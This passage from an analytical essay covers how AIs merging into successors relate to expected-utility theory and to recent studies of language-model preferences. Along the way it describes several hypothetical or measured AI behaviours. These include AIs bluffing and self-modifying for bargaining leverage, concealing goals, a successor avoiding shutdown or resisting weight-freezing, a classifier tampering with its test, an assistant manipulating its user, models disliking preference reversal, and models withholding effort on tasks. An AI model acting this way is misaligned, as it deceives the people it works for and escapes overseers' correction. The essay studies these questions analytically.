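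Ngo accepted that this works if the source code contains an explicit utility function, but not if it is a neural network that nobody can interpret. He also pointed out that joint construction could make lying more effective. An AI might demand extra cake, claiming that it will be furious without it. The claim may begin as a bluff, but the AI could then use the joint construction to replace itself with a machine that really would be furious, which would prove the claim and improve its bargaining position.

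To remove this incentive, Dai suggested that the two sides base the merger on each AI's real utility function, which they might work out from its training records. A superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at the other's original goals. Ngo was doubtful, because an AI that is better at detecting deception will face others that are better at deceiving. An AI that looks at how another behaved when it was less capable may be unable to tell a real change of goals from improved concealment. Another commenter thought that AIs might develop a way to reveal their internals to each other only if both do so, and would use it because honesty would get them a better deal.

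A further objection, from a commenter, is that incentive compatibility is too easy to satisfy to tell us which groups count as agents. Under what economists call the revelation principle, we can make any procedure honest by having it strategize for the participants. Alice would tell a machine that she likes both flavours equally, and the machine would make the uneven cut on her behalf. She would have no reason to lie, but Bob would get the same piece as before. The commenter preferred to call a group an agent to the extent that its decisions are Pareto-optimal, and to treat distrust and bargaining costs as things that make it less of one.

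Ngo anticipated this reply. He allowed that one could regard lying and broken promises as frictions that trouble any idealized theory, but he takes them as hints that the theory is wrong at a deeper level. So far the frictions explain his examples well enough. If the spouses could trust each other completely, they would want the efficient arrangement, and so would the two AIs. If the participants would abandon a procedure once they could verify each other's goals, it seems to be a sensible response to a bad situation, which the standard theory can explain. Ngo's case is stronger when the principals can't foresee what they will have to decide, or even which concepts they will use to think about it. No amount of trust would help then, because they would still have to guess what they had agreed to by adopting a fixed weighted sum.

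### Agents composed of agents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop a mathematical version of part of this idea. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the agent expects and what it is trying to bring about. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing cats. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because training a neural network typically means raising the log-probability of its training data.

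Several agents combine into one by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Lee and colleagues call this logarithmic pooling. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

With two possible outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both benefit. The pooled probability always lies between the two original ones, so at least one agent's favoured outcome becomes less likely. With three or more outcomes, all agents can gain. Suppose one agent gives three outcomes probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and another gives them 80%, 1% and 19%. With equal weights, pooling produces roughly 90%, 5% and 5%. Each agent's expected utility rises from about −0.54 to −0.51, because pooling moves probability from the outcomes that one of them dislikes to the one they both favour.

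Linear pooling, which takes the ordinary average of the probabilities, never produces a gain for one member without a loss for another. In the same example it gives 80%, 10% and 10%, and each agent's expected utility falls to about −0.81. Linear pooling amounts to letting a randomly chosen agent decide, so this result seems to count against the coin toss in Dai's paperclip case.

But Lee and colleagues compare being in the group with having sole control over the outcome. The paperclip AI would also prefer sole control, with a 0.90 chance of success, to a coin toss that gives it 0.45. It accepts the toss because its real alternative is a war that gives it 0.3. The theorem therefore describes when agents would give up sole control to join a group, a much stricter test than whether they would agree to merge.

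Lee and colleagues also show limits on how agents can combine. For some collections of agents, no set of positive weights benefits every agent. An agent made up of smaller agents may gain from joining a group while some of those smaller agents lose. They then apply the theory to large language models. In their model, drawing out a benevolent persona also strengthens a hostile counterpart, and bringing out the hostile persona before suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone.

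We can learn less from the theory about Red and Blue, because it has to use a single distribution to represent both an agent's beliefs and its goals. Red is 90% sure that its own guess at the safe's combination is right, but it wants the contents of the safe and has no preference for that combination.

### Do groups have preferences?

One critic of Garrabrant's geometric rationality raised an objection that applies equally to Ngo's procedures. People can sensibly adopt an inefficient way of making decisions to prevent lying or save effort, but this is a mechanism or an institution rather than a set of preferences. The axioms don't apply to voting rules, so a voting rule that violates independence isn't irrational, and its violation doesn't show that a person could rationally violate independence. If we want a group's preferences to satisfy the same axioms as its members' preferences, Harsanyi's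 theorem leads us to a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

This fits Dai's closing suggestion in 2008 that the standard theory was made for individuals. If the critic is right, groups need a separate theory of good procedures, and economists already have much of it as social choice and mechanism design. Dai's examples would then show that we have been applying one theory to both individuals and groups, and rationality would need no broader definition.

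In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a reason to doubt such a clean division. They argue that some groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that we can't work out from the members' views one question at a time. Suppose three AIs must decide whether to pay for a mine, which is worth doing only if there is ore and they can reach it. The first thinks both are true, the second thinks there is ore but that they can't reach it, and the third thinks there is no ore but that they could reach it if there were. Most of them believe there is ore and most believe they could reach it, but most oppose the mine.

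If the group follows the majority on each question, its views contradict each other. To act consistently, it has to overrule a majority somewhere, perhaps by paying for a mine that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit take this as a sign that the group has its own point of view. The group also has to meet standards of rationality as a group, since otherwise it couldn't pursue any goal for long. On their account, being made up of members doesn't exempt it from those standards.

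Their argument counts against the critic's objection, but it doesn't restore all the axioms. A group can avoid contradicting itself and act effectively while leaving some options unranked, as the successor that orders pizza does. Consistency in this sense doesn't require completeness, and it is far from obvious that it requires independence.

A successor is also much more clearly an agent than a committee is. After Dai's merger, the principals have shut down or given up everything they own, and one machine gathers information, forms plans and controls the resources. It would be strange to exempt that machine from standards of rationality because of how its makers chose its design. An exemption is more plausible for an agreement that two AIs carry out while both still exist, such as the coin toss before they build anything. Ngo's coalitions fall between these cases, and they resemble committees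 more closely the more independently their members can lie, threaten and withdraw.

Whether groups have preferences matters less to the completeness requirement than it first appears. Robert Aumann was questioning completeness as a requirement for individuals in 1962, and the person who can't choose between the egg and the wedding album is a single individual. If that person isn't irrational, a successor that leaves some options unranked can be defended without appealing to its having two principals. A successor that runs on random ballots does need that appeal, because if it is a single agent, it has settled for a plan that is worse for both principals than another it could have carried out.

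## What follows for models of advanced AI

We can ask whether advanced AIs will satisfy the standard axioms without deciding whether an unorthodox successor counts as rational. Dai thought these AIs might well violate the axioms. On the opposing view, we can predict how very capable AIs will choose without knowing anything about how they work, because agents that don't maximize expected utility can be exploited and capable agents avoid exploitation. Omohundro sketched an argument of this kind in 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it.

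### The argument from exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument into three premises:

1. An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
2. AI systems at least roughly as capable as people will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that an AI behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

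If capable AIs avoid exploitation, and only agents that satisfy the axioms can avoid it, then capable AIs satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximize expected utility. Developers, competition between systems, and AIs that help design other AIs will all make systems more capable. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these pressures should produce AIs that avoid exploitation.

Bales rejects all three premises but thinks each points to a weaker claim worth keeping. The first doesn't hold for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. Suppose an AI will accept no risk of some terrible outcome, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on without limit. This looks odd, but each penny reduces the risk, so the AI isn't guaranteed a loss. We can keep continuity as a simplifying assumption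 or use a more permissive theory without it, but avoiding exploitation doesn't by itself require an AI to maximize expected utility.

Bales also doubts that capable systems will always avoid exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences: two of three directors may prefer X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X. Presumably this weakness does them little harm, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh it. To exploit an AI's preferences, an outsider would have to know what they are and control something the AI wants. The outsider could also exploit the AI by lying, making threats, or understanding the stock market better, and satisfying the axioms would not protect the AI against any of these. Developers might protect an AI better by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences satisfy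 the axioms.

One of the drawbacks Bales describes resembles Dai's argument. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences can't share all three, so suppose it prefers A to C. It will then pay to exchange C for A, which its maker considers a change for the worse. An AI that breaks an axiom may therefore have reason to build a successor that breaks it too.

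Competition and improvement will still tend to push AIs to approximate expected utility maximizers more closely than they otherwise would, especially in situations they often face and in dealings where people could exploit them.

We learn little from this tendency unless we also know something about an AI's goals. If we are allowed to redescribe outcomes without limit, as Maurice did to excuse his circular preferences, any behaviour fits some utility function.

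To make predictions, we have to limit the utility functions that an AI might have. For example, an AI that gains 1 util for every game of chess it wins, at any time or place, has reason to survive and acquire resources, because both help it win more games. Bales sees some merit in the suggestion that what AIs want matters more than whether they fit the formal theory, but he would still use expected utility alongside other models.

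### The cost of computation

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree with much of this and also deny that rationality requires complete preferences. They doubt the prediction for a separate reason, that maximizing expected utility can take too much computation. They cite the economist Modibo Camara, who showed in 2022 that an agent can work out in a reasonable time choices that satisfy the axioms for certain simple kinds of utility function, but not for a large class of others.

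An agent with one of these harder utility functions might approximately maximize it and sometimes break the axioms, or it could satisfy the axioms but give up on achieving its original goals even approximately. The money pump argument is that breaking the axioms leads to losses by the agent's own standards, but here satisfying them may lead to larger losses.

This objection is independent of Dai's, because his AIs don't lack computing power. It is also less radical, because expected utility can remain the measure of success. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi quote a definition of computational rationality as finding the decisions with the highest expected utility while taking into account the resources that computation uses. An AI that is rational in this sense may look like an expected utility maximizer with little time to decide. Bales adds that an AI can compute less by using a coarser description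 of the world, though it then misses some of the complexity.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend other ways to predict what AIs will do. We can study how particular training methods shape behaviour, or ask which kinds of AI will be profitable and which will spread. Economic incentives might favour specialised AI services over general agents, for example. None of these approaches requires assuming that an AI has a utility function.

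### Unorthodox by design

These objections mostly explain why AIs might fall short of the axioms. Even the AI in Bales's example of circular preferences violates one from the start. Dai, by contrast, argues that competent AIs that satisfy every axiom have a reason to build something that doesn't. If he is right, more effort and intelligence won't remove this departure from the theory, because the AIs that built the new system wanted it.

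But this departure is likely to be small. AIs that differ only in their goals can toss a coin and build an ordinary maximizer, so mergers give us little reason to expect AIs that violate independence. Mergers might produce AIs with state-dependent utility, whose choices don't reveal a single set of beliefs. The money pump for independence doesn't work against such a successor, so the argument from exploitation gives its makers no reason to prefer a more orthodox one. Even this smaller departure requires makers that, like Red and Blue, still disagree strongly after sharing their evidence.

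### Pressure to become easy to merge with

Other forces might push AIs towards the standard theory. The post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* examines the idea that AIs become more rational as they become more intelligent, and gives reason to doubt that this always happens. A program that learns to sort examples into classes could score 100% by tampering with the test so that every example belonged to the same class. The post's author, a machine learning researcher, had found that such programs don't seem to do this even when they can.

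Commenters replied that some flaws disappear when an agent builds a successor. Suppose an AI is certain that 51 is prime, and no evidence can change its mind. It won't build this certainty into its successor, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime, but the successor then works out that 51 is 3 × 17.

Another commenter described an agent that always cares only about the next hour. It would build a successor whose fixed goal concerns only the first hour after it is built. The successor is more consistent than its maker, though its goal becomes useless once that hour ends. A third commenter expected that as AIs program their successors, their goals would drift towards ones that are easy to program, debug and reason about.

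Dai later argued that mergers could greatly increase the pressure to conform. If expected utility maximizers merge most easily, other agents have an incentive to become maximizers too, either to join a winning coalition or to defend themselves against one. Dai worried that humans, and AIs that share human values, would do this before they understood what their utility functions should be. He thought an AI could merge without writing its utility function down as a formula. It might isolate the part of its neural network that encodes its goals, and a successor could then maximize a weighted average of two such networks' outputs. AIs whose goals were easy to separate out would outcompete the rest, because they could merge.

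This doesn't contradict his 2008 argument, because the two pressures act at different stages. Before a merger, an AI benefits from having goals and beliefs that its partner can check and assign weights to. The successor that the two AIs build may still have state-dependent utility if their beliefs differ.

Ngo first thought that AIs with explicit utility functions would be too weak to matter much, just as purely symbolic AI can't compete with neural networks. Then he thought of human parallels in which simpler or more explicit goals are an advantage. Companies come close to having an explicit goal, maximizing shareholder value, which helps them raise money and buy one another. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because they reduced the messy interests of a whole country to the simpler interests of its royal family. If a small council came to control advanced AI, a dictatorship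 could easily join in return for a seat for its dictator. A democracy might find this much harder, because its citizens could object to giving their current leader so much power.

Ngo concluded that merging depends more on whether an agent's goals are legible to others than on whether it maximizes expected utility. A neural network might maximize expected utility in a way that nobody can understand, and an agent with legible goals might not maximize expected utility at all. His example of the second case was an agent that wants money but dislikes risk, but he accepted a commenter's correction that such an agent usually does maximize expected utility, with a utility function such as the logarithm of its wealth. A better example is a successor that ranks lotteries by the product of two published utility functions. It violates independence, but other agents can still understand and check its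 goal.

If Ngo is right, AIs will face less pressure to satisfy the axioms but will still face pressure to simplify their goals. Dai thought that human goals are unlikely to have the best form for building coalitions, and that people may have to change them before they are ready. Ngo had several reasons for optimism. The universe is big enough for many deals that benefit everyone. Most existing agents don't want their goals to become much simpler, so they share an interest in limiting competition that pushes them to simplify. Powerful agents might also agree to spend some resources on the values of their weaker ancestors to reduce conflict between generations.

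One commenter, who values resources roughly in proportion to their amount, didn't find the size of the universe reassuring. But the commenter thought people could compete without simplifying their goals, because an AI can have a simple instruction that refers to those complicated goals. For example, the AI could keep humans alive and later give the resources back to them.

### Which predictions survive?

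Forecasters often assume that advanced AI will keep its goals, seek resources and act as a single agent. How well these assumptions hold after a merger depends on the kind of successor. The table applies to principals with broad goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips or staples.

| How the successor chooses | Keeps its goals? | Seeks resources? | Acts as one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
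| Maximizes a fixed weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shifts its weights with the evidence | Keeps its policy while its priorities change | Yes | Yes, unless a losing principal can withdraw |
| Ranks lotteries by a product | Only if it sticks to its plans | Yes | Yes |
| Acts only when every principal agrees | Yes, unless all agree to a change | Yes, if every principal gains | Only where the principals agree |
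| Lets representatives bargain, bid or vote | Its goals change with its members' influence | Usually | Least of all |

Seeking resources is the safest prediction because it follows from the principals' goals, not from the axioms. If extra resources help both principals, they increase both a weighted sum of the two utilities and their product, and both principals will agree to acquire them. A successor that needs unanimous consent turns down resources only when they would help one principal at another's expense.

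It is harder to predict whether a successor will keep its goals. A successor whose weights shift with the evidence may suddenly start to favour Red over Blue. An observer could mistake this for a change of goals, but the successor is still carrying out its original policy, and that policy gives it reason to resist anyone who tries to freeze its weights. A successor that ranks lotteries by a product will keep to its plan only if it is resolute or has modified itself to do so.

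Some researchers hope that incomplete preferences will make AI safer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that earns rewards for carrying out its current instruction. If it adds up its rewards across instructions, it has an incentive to manipulate its user into giving easier ones. They suggest an assistant that doesn't rank histories against each other when their sequences of instructions differ. It would still do its best with each instruction but would have no reliable tendency to steer its user towards different ones. They adapted this idea from Thornley's work on AIs that might resist shutdown.

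Merging a paperclip AI with a staple AI creates a successor with incomplete preferences, but not about shutdown. The two AIs disagree about what their successor should make, but both lose if someone shuts it down. A successor that acts only when both agree would therefore still prefer to avoid shutdown. Incomplete preferences help only if the AI has no preference about the choices that people want it to leave alone.

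### Do current models' choices fit a utility function?

Researchers have begun to measure how closely existing AIs, mostly large language models, fit the theory. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random variation in the answers.

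A utility function fitted the choices of more capable models better. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

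Some of the results concern the predictions about goals and power. Larger models were less willing to accept a future in which their preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show current models actively resisting such changes. The models moderately favoured outcomes that would give them non-coercive power, and this didn't vary consistently with size. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give them coercive power.

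Larger models weren't closer to the standard theory in every respect. Their choices between money now and more money later were a better fit for hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience is strongest over short delays. An agent that reapplies such a discount each day will plan to be patient tomorrow and then change its mind.

The experiment also provides little evidence about completeness, because the models had to answer either A or B. Mazeika and colleagues took greater decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences, but someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album would also name one if forced to. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice.

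A model can also state a preference without having to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. Each model was given 900 pairs of questions and chose which question in each pair to answer. As before, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models often choose an option because of its position, which alone can produce circular preferences. Without the six models most biased by position, the correlation was −0.60, and a measure based only on rankings no longer showed a clear trend. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation among the less biased models was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues think the results for all the models are more representative, because preferences that depend on the order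 of the options are incoherent whatever the cause.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on one axiom at a time. The models chose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and levels of risk. All of them got a perfect score for preferring portfolios with higher returns and lower risk, and their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the other two. The third option was always clearly worse than one of the others, yet scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. This rule is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. The study's "completeness" score also doesn't test the completeness axiom. It measures only how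 reliably a model answers with one of the available labels.

To infer an agent's utilities from its choices under uncertainty, we need to know its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for both probabilities and decisions in four kinds of medical case. The models had to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then found the utilities for false positives, false negatives and deferrals that best explained each model's decisions. Combined with the model's stated probabilities, these utilities matched between 61% and 82% of its decisions. The utilities that the models reported matched only 24% to 60%.

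When Yamin and colleagues included a model's own probability estimate in the question, the match rose to between 85% and 100%. But the best-fitting penalties also changed, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. Information about beliefs had changed the models' apparent values, although standard decision theory treats beliefs and values as separate.

Language models are also inconsistent when they judge what other people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate how much a person with given tastes would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model estimates that someone would pay at most $500 for one flight and $400 for another, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between them when the first costs $100 more. The two kinds of estimate often disagreed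 by large amounts, and averaging repeated answers didn't remove the disagreement. No single utility function in dollars could reproduce both kinds. Although the models weren't reporting their own preferences, a successor that has to work out what its principals want would need to make the same kind of judgement.

Even when a model's choices fit a utility function, that function may not guide its other behaviour, such as how hard it works for the outcomes it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entries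 written for the model's favoured outcomes 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could write better entries, since those written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons with entries written without one.

### From measurements to mergers

None of these experiments studied a merger, so they can't confirm or refute Dai's prediction about successors. They are more relevant to his starting point, a pair of AIs that satisfy the standard axioms. Current models satisfy them only partly. If future models come closer, that won't count against Dai, because he assumes that the AIs creating the successor satisfy the axioms, even though the successor doesn't. The experiments also tested transitivity much more thoroughly than independence, completeness or whether utility varies with the state, which matter more in the disputed cases. A direct test would give two systems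 different goals or beliefs, let them choose a successor together, and check whether it violates the axioms.

People already delegate some decisions to AI. Buchanan and Foster mention models that negotiate for a principal, gather the information that determines lending decisions, and advise households on saving and investing. These principals keep their own resources, so deals between their agents are trades in Dai's sense, not mergers.

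Even so, a principal can't give instructions for every decision in advance, and the model's own tendencies determine the rest. Buchanan and Foster's 12 models were all risk-averse, but the strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold. Two principals who shared an AI would therefore need to agree on its attitude to risk as well as its goals. Buchanan and Foster trained one small model to adopt two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both targets. Principals may therefore be able to train a successor to follow at least this part of a bargain.
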